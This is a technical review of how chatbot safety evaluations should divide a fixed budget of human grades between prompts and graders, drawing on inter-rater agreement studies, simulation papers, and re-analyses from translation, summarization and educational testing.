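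Jafari and colleagues attribute such differences to clinical outlook and doubt that more training would remove them. The psychiatrists had already spent 90 minutes together calibrating their use of the scales. The researchers worry that longer discussion would only teach the panel to conform, and that there may be no correct answer to find.

The interviews make it plausible that outlook affected the ratings, but they took place after the grading, when people can find principled reasons for scores they gave on instinct. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. The paper also describes the harm scale inconsistently. In the methods, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in the results, higher scores mean more harm. This makes it unclear what outlook the psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries had. That person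 gave the highest scores for harm, and so either found the replies dangerous or thought them fairly safe but poorly written.

It seems that a clearer rubric could also settle the disagreement about boundaries. If the rubric specified whether a reply must state that it comes from an AI, both psychiatrists could apply the rule even if they disagreed with it.

### Twenty-seven doctors and a slider

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, recruited 27 doctors online to check the results of an automated audit. Each doctor read about 16 exchanges, each with one message from a simulated user and one chatbot reply, and rated them on a slider from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful). The doctors had an instruction sheet with worked examples, but the study doesn't describe any calibration session. Of the 10 who gave a specialty, most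 were general practitioners or other non-specialists.

The ICC(2,1) was 0.31 for the 104 exchanges that at least two doctors graded. Agreement should have been easier on this sample, because the researchers had used the automated scores to select exchanges evenly from safe to harmful, so there were large differences to detect. An ICC of 0.31 here is arguably worse than 0.27 on replies that were all of similar quality.

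Another rough split of the variance comes from the correlation between two doctors' grades of the same exchange, which was 0.41 after the researchers subtracted each doctor's average to remove severity. If the ICC of 0.31 still includes severity, the variance without severity is 0.31/0.41, or 76%, of the total. Severity then accounts for about 24%, differences between the exchanges for 31% and the remainder for 45%. These percentages are approximate because the doctors shared few exchanges and each doctor's average depends on which 16 exchanges that doctor read. But severity's share is again much larger than the pilot's 6%.

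### Clinicians who mostly agreed

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians grade 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians assigned to each. The clinicians graded five dimensions, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. For each dimension, they chose "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant".

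All three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 judgements (74.7%), exactly two agreed on another 113, and all three differed on one. On average, a pair of clinicians agreed 83% of the time. Alpha was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.82.

The form had 30 specific items, each with a definition, instead of a request for an overall impression. For example, an item might cover whether the chatbot had provided crisis resources when needed. The most serious problem on a dimension determined its rating. Under the rubric, a chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI gets "suboptimal" on boundaries, which settles the question that divided the psychiatrists.

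In 27.5% of the disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm", the opposite ends of the scale. This is probably partly because the most serious problem in a response determines its rating. If one clinician thinks a chatbot failed to offer a crisis line and the other thinks a vague suggestion was enough, that difference alone can put their ratings at opposite ends.

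### Why the clinician studies differ

| Study | Graders | Material | Guidance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 single replies | Eight 5-point scales, 90-minute calibration | ICC(2,1) 0.27 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 doctors | 375 single exchanges | One 10-point slider, written examples | ICC(2,1) 0.31 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 mental health clinicians | 90 whole conversations | 30-item form, training, calibration, feedback | Alpha 0.77 |

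The detailed form and the training probably explain much of the high agreement in the VERA-MH study, but almost everything else differed too. Its clinicians read whole conversations, in which a chatbot has several chances to do something clearly right or wrong. The simulated users ranged from people with no suicidal thoughts to people in immediate danger, so some judgements were easy.

The choice of graders probably also affected how much they disagreed. Jafari and colleagues deliberately recruited psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical approaches, which makes disagreement more likely. The six VERA-MH clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and may have shared training and habits. The company also had an interest in a good result. Clinicians from outside the company might agree less often, even with the same form.

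The coefficients aren't directly comparable either. An ICC treats a one-point difference on a scale as a minor disagreement, whereas the alpha in the VERA-MH study treats all disagreements as equally large. Alpha stayed between 0.76 and 0.81 when the researchers recalculated it to account for the order of the categories, and when they removed judgements that followed automatically from the first dimension.

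None of the three studies measured agreement before and after training, so they can't show how much training helps. Bentley and colleagues gave feedback after each batch of 30 conversations, but cumulative alpha fell from 0.81 after the first batch to 0.78 and then 0.77. Feedback may have prevented a larger decline, but it didn't visibly raise agreement. A better test would randomly assign clinicians to grade the same conversations with either a slider or the 30-item form.

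A rubric can also produce agreement by taking decisions away from graders. The clinicians who used the VERA-MH form didn't have to agree on whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI, because the rubric's developers had already decided that. The unsafe rate therefore varies much less from grader to grader, but it depends more on the developers' choices, and adding graders won't reveal whether those choices were bad.

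### Agreement figures that flatter the graders

Some safety studies report agreement in ways that may make individual graders look more consistent than they are. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers. To check the study's automated grader, three clinicians each graded the same 30 conversations on 22 criteria. At least two of the three chose the same category for 612 of 658 judgements, or 93%.

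That standard is lenient, since three people choosing at random among the four options (met, partly met, missed and not applicable) would meet it 62.5% of the time. In the VERA-MH study, at least two of three clinicians agreed on 99.8% of judgements, but all three agreed on only 74.7%. Most of the SAFE-Teen judgements were also about whether a criterion applied to the conversation, which is often easier to decide than whether the chatbot met it.

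A majority vote can hide even more disagreement. In *GRANDGUARD*, a study of chatbot safety for older people, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked their own labels against a crowd's. They collected 20 "safe" or "unsafe" labels for each of 100 prompts and 100 responses. The majority vote agreed well with the researchers' labels (kappa 0.78 for prompts and 0.81 for responses).

These figures describe the crowd's collective verdict. Suppose each person matches the researchers' label only 65% of the time, independently of the others, and half the items are unsafe. The majority vote of 20 people would match the label about 91% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.82. Yet any two people would agree on only 54.5% of items, for a kappa of 0.09. The real graders may have been much better than that, but we can't tell from the published kappas. An evaluator who chose to use one grader per prompt because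 of such a figure could get much less reliable labels than expected.

### What these grades imply for the split

Severity accounts for roughly an estimated sixth of the variance for the DICES crowd and a quarter for the doctors with the slider. An evaluator using similar graders therefore needs more of them than we would expect from the pilot. With the doctors' variance components, the best crossed design for 1,200 grades would have about 40 prompts and 30 graders, instead of the 85 prompts and 14 graders calculated from the pilot. An evaluator using clinicians with a detailed form may need far fewer graders, but the published VERA-MH figures don't separate the clinicians' severity from the rest of their disagreement.

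The prompt shares are harder to apply to another evaluation because they depend on which prompts each study chose. DICES chose conversations that tried to provoke the chatbot, DIVE chose images that had already divided people, and the doctors' study chose exchanges that covered the full range from safe to harmful. Each choice changes the variance between prompts, and therefore every percentage in the split. A team planning its own evaluation still needs a pilot with its own kind of prompts.

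All the conversations in DICES are with one chatbot, LaMDA, so the dataset is also limited for comparing models. The data can't show whether the strict graders were strict in general or only about LaMDA's way of writing. General strictness would cancel out in a comparison. The data also can't show whether a conversation that most graders flagged contains a provocation that would draw unsafe replies from every chatbot or only from LaMDA. Adding more graders to DICES would not help answer either question.

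The psychiatrists' released ratings could support estimates of the interactions between models, prompts and graders, since all three psychiatrists rated replies from four models to the same 90 messages. The published results suggest an interaction between models and graders. The psychiatrists' ratings for boundaries were on average 0.92 points from the panel's mean for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok-4. If the psychiatrists had differed only in general severity, the two figures would have been about the same. Because one psychiatrist gave almost every reply a 2, the ranking of the models on boundaries depended almost entirely on the other two.

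## Simulations of a fixed grading budget

Unusually, DICES-350 has more than a hundred grades for every conversation. Many datasets have about five per prompt, too few to determine how 20 or 100 would have changed the results. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have therefore simulated the missing grades in four papers published between 2023 and 2026. Their best-known conclusion, as Korn and Welty summarize it, is that reliable evaluation often needs more than ten graders per prompt. The square-root rule recommends that many only when prompts are expensive or graders' quirks and slips are very large.

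### How the simulator works

The simulated models label text, for example by calling a comment toxic or harmless, rather than writing responses. The better model is the one whose labels match people's more closely. A prompt here is a piece of text that both people and models label.

The first version of the simulator comes from Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*. The version in *Forest vs Tree* handles categories such as "safe" and "unsafe", and works like this:

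1. For each prompt, draw the share of people who would choose each label, using a probability distribution fitted to a real dataset.
2. Draw *K* human grades according to those shares. These are the reference.
3. Draw *K* answers for model A according to the same shares, so that A matches human opinion as well as any model could.
4. Mix the shares with random noise, and draw *K* answers for model B from the mixture.
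5. Score both models against the reference and record how far A is ahead.
6. Pool the two models' answers, deal them out at random to two imaginary models, and record the gap between those.

Repeating the last step many times shows how large a gap arises by chance between equally good models. The p-value is the share of these chance gaps that are at least as large as A's lead, averaged over many simulated evaluations. Because the researchers made B worse on purpose, a good design gives a small p-value. They count a design as sufficient if the p-value is below 0.05. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, a one-sided test at the 5% level would then detect the difference about three times in four.

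The amount of noise is $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.3, B's shares are 70% human opinion and 30% noise. If 80% of people would call a comment toxic and the noise value for that comment is 40%, B calls it toxic 68% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%).

Wein and colleagues' original simulator used ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and made B worse by moving its average rating on each prompt up or down by a random amount. They used it to compare statistical methods, with 1,000 prompts and five responses per prompt throughout. When B's ratings moved by up to 0.1, the p-value for one common measure was 0.000002 with five responses per prompt and 0.12 with one. But five responses cost five times as much as one, so this comparison doesn't show whether it would have been better to spend the money on more prompts.

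### Matching the majority or matching the split

The preferred number of grades depends heavily on how the simulator scores a match. *Plurality accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the most common label among a model's answers is the same as the most common label among the human grades.

*Total variation* compares the shares of every label. If a share $a_c$ of the model's answers and a share $g_c$ of the human grades are label $c$, the distance on one prompt is

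$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |a_c - g_c|$$

With two labels, this is just the difference between the two shares of "unsafe". The model's score is the average distance over all prompts, and lower is better. Here are two invented prompts, with the share of "unsafe" labels from ten people and ten answers from each model:

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 70% | 60% | 100% |
| Prompt 2 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
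| Plurality accuracy | | 50% | 100% |
| Average total variation | | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Model B does better on accuracy because it matches the majority both times. Model A does better on total variation because its answers are split roughly the way people's are. *Forest vs Tree* leaves out the factor of one half in total variation, which doubles the distances but doesn't change any comparison.

Measures that use the whole spread of opinion, such as total variation, are *distribution-sensitive*. The papers also use Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two sets of shares are, and "wins", the share of prompts on which one model matches people more closely than the other does.

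With one grade and one answer per prompt, the total variation distance is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they don't, so its average is one minus the accuracy. The best design can therefore differ between the two measures only when *K* is above 1.

### Up to 100 grades per prompt

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used the simulator to vary the split between prompts and graders. They fitted it to seven datasets of ratings, mostly of toxic, hateful or offensive text. Their main measure was *mean absolute error*, the distance between the model's average rating and the human average on each prompt, averaged over prompts. They concluded that even five to ten ratings per prompt are too few for many common measures. With 1,000 prompts, a significant result on mean absolute error required at least 25 graders per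 prompt.

When B's ratings moved by up to 0.1, grading each prompt 100 times gave the best result at the smallest sufficient budget in six of the seven datasets. For a Stanford dataset of toxic comments, that budget was 2,000 grades, or 20 comments with 100 grades each. For a set of tweets about Brexit, it was 100,000. For the seventh dataset, on hate speech, five or ten grades per prompt worked best.

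Most of these datasets have only three to six grades per prompt, so the simulated panels of 100 depend on an assumption about how the other graders would have answered. Homan and colleagues assumed that ratings of each prompt follow a normal distribution, with values beyond either end of the scale set to that end. They acknowledge that the data are too sparse to show the true distribution.

### The results of Forest vs Tree

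Pandita and colleagues tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 grades and values of *K* from 1 to 500. They fitted the simulator to five sets of labels: the toxic comments, DICES, D3code (a cross-cultural dataset on offensiveness), and two questions about job-related tweets. The table shows the smallest sufficient budget with $\varepsilon$ = 0.3 and the *K* that gave the lowest p-value at that budget. The last column divides the budget by *K*.

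| Dataset | Number of labels | Accuracy: grades | Accuracy: *K* | Total variation: grades | Total variation: *K* | Total variation: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES | 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3code | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 5 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 12 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

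For every dataset, 1,000 grades or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with *K* above 10. The advice to use more than ten graders comes from this result. Korn and Welty's summary describes the range from 100 to 50,000 as the number of prompts, but in the paper it is the total number of grades.

For accuracy, on the other hand, one or two grades per prompt usually worked best. The exception was a dataset with 12 labels. In extra simulations with invented data, the best number of grades per prompt (*K*) for accuracy rose from 1 to 10 to 80 as the number of labels rose from two to five to 12, which suggests that the number of labels matters. Safety grades usually have two or three labels.

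The designs that did best on total variation had very few prompts. In one case, a single tweet and 240 graders were enough to distinguish the two models in the simulation. No developer would choose between two chatbots based on one prompt, so this result is more useful for understanding how the simulator makes B worse than for deciding how to run an evaluation.

The saving from a high *K* is also smaller than the contrast between 1 and 120 suggests. Since the two measures are equivalent at *K* = 1, the accuracy columns also show how total variation performs with single grades. For DICES, grading six conversations 80 times each takes about half as many grades as grading 1,000 conversations once each. For the toxic comments, the high-*K* design needs 1,000 grades instead of 2,500. These ratios are rough because the researchers tested only nine budgets.

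### Why three to five grades can be worse than one

Pandita and colleagues also report how often A came out ahead of B when 2,500 grades of toxic comments were divided in different ways:

| Grades per comment | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ahead on accuracy | 86% | 70% | 65% | 56% | 48% | 41% | 23% |
| A ahead on total variation | 86% | 78% | 77% | 77% | 80% | 82% | 87% |

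One grade per comment does better than five on both measures. On total variation, it takes 250 grades per comment to do better than one, and then only by one percentage point. These results support Korn and Welty's criticism of the usual three to five grades, but they support reducing the number to one about as well as raising it to 250.

Accuracy gets worse because majority voting hides B's faults. On the comment that 80% of people would call toxic, 80% of A's answers would therefore say "toxic", compared with 68% of B's. With one grade and one answer each, A matches the grade 68% of the time and B 61%. With 101 of each, the majority of people's grades and of each model's answers is almost certain to be "toxic", so the difference disappears. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.3 and two labels, noise cannot change B's long-run majority on a prompt where more than 71% of people agree.

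Dorner and Hardt's case for single labels is different because their classifiers give one answer per example, so voting improves only the human labels. In the simulator, voting also makes the worse model look better.

Total variation avoids this problem. As *K* grows, A's measured distance from people on this comment approaches zero and B's approaches 12 points. At moderate values of *K*, chance differences between small samples still obscure much of that gap, and the budget already covers far fewer comments.

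The preference for a high *K* also depends on using p-values. At the budgets in the first table, the narrowest confidence intervals for total variation came from one to eight grades per prompt. More grades made the intervals wider but also tended to make the gap between the models larger. The best design may therefore depend on whether the goal is to find out if the models differ or to get the narrowest interval.

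### Following each grader across prompts

All these simulations treat grades of different prompts as independent, as if nobody graded more than one. They therefore leave out severity. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped the fitted distributions and resampled real grades instead, using datasets that record who gave each one. They compared three ways of doing this:

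- **Same panel throughout.** Draw prompts at random, then draw one panel of graders and use its grades for every prompt. This needs crossed data, such as DICES-350.
- **New panel for each prompt.** Draw prompts, then draw graders separately for each prompt from the people who graded it.
- **Batches.** Draw batches of prompts that the same people graded, then draw prompts and graders within each batch. This suits the toxic comments, which people graded in batches of 20.

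All the draws within these schemes allow repeats, except that the description of the third doesn't say whether the same batch can appear twice. Model A's answers are the grades of another panel drawn in the same way. Model B's are too, but with a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of them altered. The paper's mean absolute error compares the shares of each label, so it is much like total variation. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.3, the smallest sufficient budgets were:

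| Data and scheme | Accuracy: grades | Accuracy: *K* | Mean absolute error: grades | Mean absolute error: *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, same panel | 5,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 100 |
| DICES, new panels | 5,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Toxic comments, new panels | 500 | 1 | 500 | 9 |
| Toxic comments, batches | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 20 |

For the toxic comments, including the batches raised the budget needed for accuracy from 500 grades to 2,500. Each grader's severity now affected up to 20 comments, but one grade per comment was still best. For DICES, using the same panel left both budgets unchanged, although the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045.

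The choice between the same panel and new panels mattered more when B was only slightly worse. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, accuracy on DICES reached significance at 25,000 grades with new panels, but not even at 50,000 with the same panel. Mean absolute error reached significance at 1,000 grades with new panels and 2,500 with the same panel.

A likely explanation is that neither small nor large panels work well for accuracy. The graders' severity limits a small panel's precision no matter how many conversations they grade, and voting in a large panel hides B's mistakes.

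Pandita and colleagues conclude that ignoring who gave each grade makes p-values too small, and recommend more graders per prompt. They are right about p-values when one panel grades everything. But in that design, *K* is both the number of graders per prompt and the total number of different graders, so the simulation can't show which of the two needs to be larger. Drawing a new panel for each conversation from all 123 DICES graders is close to a rotating design, so the comparison between the schemes can also be taken as evidence for rotation. In the harder case, rotation reduced the budget needed for mean absolute error from 2,500 grades to 1,000.

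The 123 graders seem to include the 19 whom the DICES team excluded for poor work. If so, the simulated panels probably differ from one another more than panels of carefully checked graders would.

### Resampling can't add people or prompts

DICES-350 has only 350 conversations, so a simulation with 50,000 grades and *K* = 1 uses each one about 143 times. The repeats make the simulated evaluation look more precise, but they can't show how the models would do on kinds of provocation that aren't in the dataset. Likewise, a simulation that draws 100 graders from a pool of 123 can't include anyone stricter than the strictest grader in that pool.

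This problem is more serious for the toxic comments, because each has only five grades. If 90% of people would call a comment toxic, all five graders will call it toxic 59% of the time. When they do, resampling their grades never produces a dissenting grade, even in a simulated panel of 100. On average, resampling understates the variance between people's grades of the same comment by a fifth, which makes single grades look more reliable than they are.

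When Pandita and colleagues kept only five of the DICES graders, the p-values behaved much like those for the toxic comments. The researchers suggest that the small number of graders may be the cause. The toxicity results may therefore favor single grades partly because the data came from so few graders.

The two simulators also give different results. On DICES with $\varepsilon$ = 0.3, *Forest vs Tree* needs 1,000 grades at *K* = 1 for accuracy, while resampling with new panels needs 5,000 at *K* = 40. For D3code, the best *K* for accuracy is 2 in *Forest vs Tree* and 100 with resampling. For the toxic comments, resampling needs the smaller budget, 500 grades compared with 2,500. Neither simulation in these comparisons tracks graders across prompts, so severity can't explain the differences. They must come from how each simulator represents human opinion or adds noise, and $\varepsilon$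 = 0.3 may not harm B equally in both. An evaluator shouldn't copy a particular budget or *K* from either paper.

### Would the result apply to a safety evaluation?

In the simulator, very few prompts are enough because model A's true answers match human opinion exactly, so model B's can never be closer to it on any prompt. *Forest vs Tree* uses the same fraction $\varepsilon$ for every prompt but draws new noise for each one, so B is further from human opinion on some prompts than on others. Between real models, the model-by-prompt interaction favours each model on some prompts.

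For a rough calculation, suppose that human opinion and the noise are both spread evenly between 0% and 100% "unsafe", and that $\varepsilon$ = 0.3. B's share of "unsafe" answers then differs from the human share by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7 points between prompts. With unlimited grades, about four prompts would give 80% power to detect that B is worse. The two invented chatbots discussed earlier needed at least 126 prompts because their unsafe rates differed by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between prompts.

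A small interaction removes most of the penalty for a high *K*. If two chatbots answer the same prompts and each gets $M$ grades, the standard error of the difference between their unsafe rates, leaving out the graders' term, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(K\sigma^2_{mp} + \sigma^2_{mpg})}{M}}$$

With 1,000 grades per model and the earlier remainder of 0.060, this gives:

| Grades per prompt | Prompts | Interaction of 0.020 | Interaction of 0.001 |
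|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 points | 1.8 points |

With the smaller interaction, ten grades per prompt are nearly as good as one, so even a slight advantage from measuring the spread of opinion can make a high *K* the best choice. With the larger interaction, that advantage would have to make up for a standard error almost twice as large as with one grade per prompt.

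Each simulated model gives *K* answers per prompt, but only the human grades count towards the budget, so a higher *K* adds information about the models at no extra cost. When evaluators compare chatbots, they usually buy several grades of one response, and the extra grades don't show what else the model might have replied.

Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their method to models that write text by dropping the reference and simulating only the grades that each model's responses receive. They haven't tested this, and it would need a different way of making B worse, because their simulator is as likely to move B's ratings up as down. Both models therefore have the same average rating, apart from effects at the ends of the scale. An evaluation that compared average harmfulness would find almost no difference between them, however large the budget.

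The simulations apply more directly to a program meant to predict how people would label a response. Even there, measuring the match to human opinion doesn't always take many grades per prompt. Korn and Welty say that more raters are the only way to capture the full variation in opinion, which is true if the goal is to learn how people are divided over one particular response. But a team that only wants to know which model predicts the division better can use the *Brier score*, a squared-error measure from weather forecasting.

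Suppose a model predicts that a share $q$ of people would call a response unsafe, and the true share is $p$. One person's grade $x$ is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The expected squared error is

$$E\left[(q-x)^2\right] = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term is the same for every model, so the model with the lower average score has predictions closer to the true shares. A single grade is a very noisy measure of this, but the noise averages out over many responses. With the same evenly spread opinions and noise as in the rough calculation, about 200 responses graded once each would meet the simulator's standard for detecting B. That assumes the evaluator knows each model's shares exactly, which takes many answers from the models but no extra grades from people. These 200 or so grades are in the same range as the 250 to 1,000 needed with total variation in *Forest vs Tree*, but they cover about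 200 responses instead of one to eight.

None of the four papers tests its recommended designs by collecting new grades. Pandita and colleagues say in *Forest vs Tree* that doing so would cost more than their laboratory can afford. Pandita and Homan's thesis proposal, *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, published in July 2026, still lists this test as future work. Existing human ratings of translations suggest the opposite design, with more texts and one rating each.

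## Past evaluations re-analysed with different splits

Researchers who study translation, text summarization and education often have several real grades for every response. They can leave some grades out to check what results a different split would have given. None of this work is about safety, so the results carry over only to safety evaluations that resemble these studies in certain ways.

### Would a second study give the same ranking?

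*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used ratings of machine translations from English into German and Chinese. Professional translators marked each error as major or minor, a formula turned the marks into a score, and each system's average score determined its rank. Fifteen systems translated 181 documents into German, and 13 systems translated them into Chinese. For each document, three translators from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese graded every system's version.

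Nobody knows the true ranking, so the researchers measured how often a repeat of the study would agree with the original. Suppose one study finds that system A is significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D. A second study agrees if it also puts A ahead of B and C ahead of D, by any margin. The *stable ranking probability* is the share of ordered pairs of studies that agree.

A study that finds no significant differences counts as agreeing with every other study, because it has no finding that a repeat could reverse. This hardly matters for these translations, since many systems were so far apart that almost every simulated study detected the difference. But a tiny study of four similar chatbots could look perfectly stable. Riley and colleagues also tried about a dozen other measures and reached the same conclusions.

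The re-analysis compared single and double grades by simulating 100 studies of each size and design, drawing documents at random and then choosing from the three grades available for each translation. Studies with single grades covered *n* documents and studies with double grades covered *n*/2, so both used the same number of grades. Single grades consistently gave a more stable ranking.

Riley and colleagues interpret this as a sign that documents add more noise than graders do. But by the error formula for comparing models, grading each document once should work better whenever some documents suit one system better than another, even if graders add more noise than documents. The result is still useful because the prediction held for real translators, whose grades may not fit the formula's assumptions.

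The simulated studies probably agree more often than real repeat studies would, because they all draw on the same 181 documents and the same few translators. Riley and colleagues set up the comparison so that two simulated studies share the same number of grades on average under either design, so the overlap shouldn't determine which design does better.

The result applies to ranking systems against each other. Scoring a single translation accurately takes at least 15 grades, according to a 2015 study of untrained online graders by Graham, Baldwin and Mathur, which Riley and colleagues cite. The simulations that favoured more than ten grades per prompt also had a different aim, which was to match the spread of human opinion.

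### Which grader gets which translation

The ranking of systems was far more stable when one person graded all the systems' versions of a document than when each version could go to any grader. For German, the stable ranking probability roughly doubled. When the same person grades every version, their strictness and their reactions to the particular text cancel, as in the comparison of two chatbots. A weaker rule gave each grader the same number of translations from every system, but from different documents. That cancels strictness but not reactions to particular texts, and it generally helped less.

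Dividing the grading equally gave the most stable ranking for German, but very unequal shares did better for Chinese, even though two people then did nearly all the grading. Riley and colleagues point out that pairs of Chinese graders agreed more than German ones about the overall ranking (average rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.69) but less about individual documents (0.29 and 0.40). Disagreements about individual documents average out when a person grades many of them, so that person ends up with much the same ranking as a colleague would.

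However, part of the advantage may come from the simulation, because the studies being compared used the same documents. If one of three people grades each half, two studies will use the same two people about one time in nine, and will agree automatically because they contain the same grades. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, which seems right for anyone unsure whether their graders would rank the systems alike.

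The paper also tested whether adjusting the scores afterwards could make up for a poor assignment of graders. The best adjustment was to subtract each grader's average from their scores and divide by their standard deviation. It helped a little in well-designed studies, but a lot when workloads were uneven or different people graded different systems. A safety team can use the adjusted scores to rank systems, but they no longer show the rate of unsafe responses. The adjustment also removes real differences if one grader happens to get the more provocative prompts.

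Later translation studies, including *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (2024) and *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), have followed the advice to give all versions of a text to the same grader. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues also showed several versions together on the screen. With three versions instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, and the average gap between two graders' scores fell from 20 points to 17 out of 100. If grades cost 31% less and prompts cost the same, the square-root rule raises the best number of grades per prompt by about a fifth. However, a strong translation slightly lowered the scores of the others on the screen, a kind of carry-over that a counterbalanced design avoids.

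### Summaries graded by the crowd

Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit untrained graders, a case covered by an earlier study, *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021). It had 60 online workers judge five summaries of each of 100 news articles, four written by computer and one reference summary. Three workers graded each batch of five articles, and nobody graded more than one batch. The researchers ran separate studies of coherence and repetition.

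Graders agreed poorly on individual summaries, with an alpha of 0.22 for coherence on a seven-point scale. But when Steen and Markert split the data into halves with no graders or articles in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. This split is closer to a real repeat than the translation simulations are, but a high correlation is fairly easy to get with only five sets of summaries of quite different quality.

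They then compared giving each grader separate articles with having three graders share the same articles, keeping the number of judgements equal. The design with separate articles always predicted the full study's scores at least as well, and usually better. In further simulations, it was also more likely to detect a real difference between systems.

Collecting one grade per output doesn't make it safe to use very few graders. Steen and Markert simulated equally good systems with three people grading everything, and common significance tests found a difference about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The tests didn't account for graders differing in which systems they preferred (the model-by-grader interaction), and adding articles doesn't reduce this variation. Differences in grader severity can't explain the false positives, because the same people graded every system.

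Few researchers have followed the advice. In Steen and Markert's survey, only five of 95 evaluations collected one grade per summary. Steen's *Holistic Evaluation of Text Summarization* includes a smaller survey of papers from 2024, in which five evaluations reported the number of grades per summary and none collected just one. Steen adds that single grades are unreliable for judging individual summaries.

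### Two graders or twice as many essays

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied a G-study and D-study to a Chinese exam for American students. Thirty students each wrote two stories and two email replies. Two trained exam graders and seven language models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 pieces on a scale of 0 to 6.

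With one human grader, students needed to answer four prompts of each type to reach the target generalizability coefficient of 0.80. With two graders, two prompts of each type gave a coefficient of 0.81. Song and colleagues present this as a saving in prompts, but both designs need four grades per task type. The saving is in students' time, since they write four 15-minute pieces instead of eight, which takes one hour rather than two. A chatbot can answer four more prompts at almost no cost, so a safety evaluator has less reason to add a second grader.

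The published variance components also allow a comparison with designs that the study didn't consider, in which each grader takes one prompt and grades every student's answer to it:

| Prompts per type | Human graders | Grades per student | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, grading everything | 8 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1, grading everything | 6 | 0.799 |
| 2 | 2, both grading everything | 8 | 0.81 |
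| 2 | 4, one for each prompt | 4 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 8, one for each prompt | 8 | 0.89 |

Three prompts with one grader miss the target by only 0.001. Four graders who each grade a different prompt do as well as two who grade every prompt, with half as many grades. This assignment also worked best for translations. The coefficients are approximate because they come from 30 students and only two human graders.

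With two prompts and two graders, the coefficient for the language models was 0.71, although calculating it from the printed variance components gives 0.68. The variance specific to one combination of student, prompt and grader was more than four times as large for the models as for the people. A panel of one person and two models was more reliable than a panel of three models. But for the email replies, adding a second model to a panel of one person and one model lowered reliability, because two-thirds of the score then came from models.

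### People vary more between tasks than graders do

The most extensive evidence for buying more prompts comes from practical tests in schools and the US military. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) estimated variance components for five of these tests, including the California science assessment in Brennan's review. In each, the largest source of error was the person-by-task interaction, meaning that different people did well on different tasks.

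| Test | People tested | Variance from person-by-task interaction | Tasks needed for a coefficient of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science experiments | 50 | 82% | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | 15 |
| California science | 120 | 48% | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 26 | 60% | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 150 | 55% | 35 |

The last column assumes one grader. The published reliability for a single Marine Corps task implies closer to 30 tasks than 35. The variance components for graders were zero or negligible in all five tests, and Shavelson and colleagues conclude that one well-trained grader may be enough.

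Some of the variation attributed to tasks was variation between occasions. When 26 pupils did two science tasks in May and again in October, the interaction between pupil, task and occasion made up 59% of the variance, and the interaction between pupil and task that persisted across both occasions made up 32%. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a later re-analysis, confirmed that both contribute and points out that choosing more similar tasks won't remove the part that changes with the occasion. Similarly, choosing more similar prompts won't remove random variation in a chatbot's responses.

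Grader variance was probably low largely because of how these tests were scored. The Marine Corps examiners were retired non-commissioned officers who marked up to 36 steps per task as right or wrong. Deciding whether a rifleman carried out a step takes much less judgement than deciding whether a reply is harmful, and small disagreements partly cancel when a score combines many steps. Training teaches graders to score the remaining unclear cases the same way. As with the VERA-MH form, the rubric also specifies in advance which steps matter.

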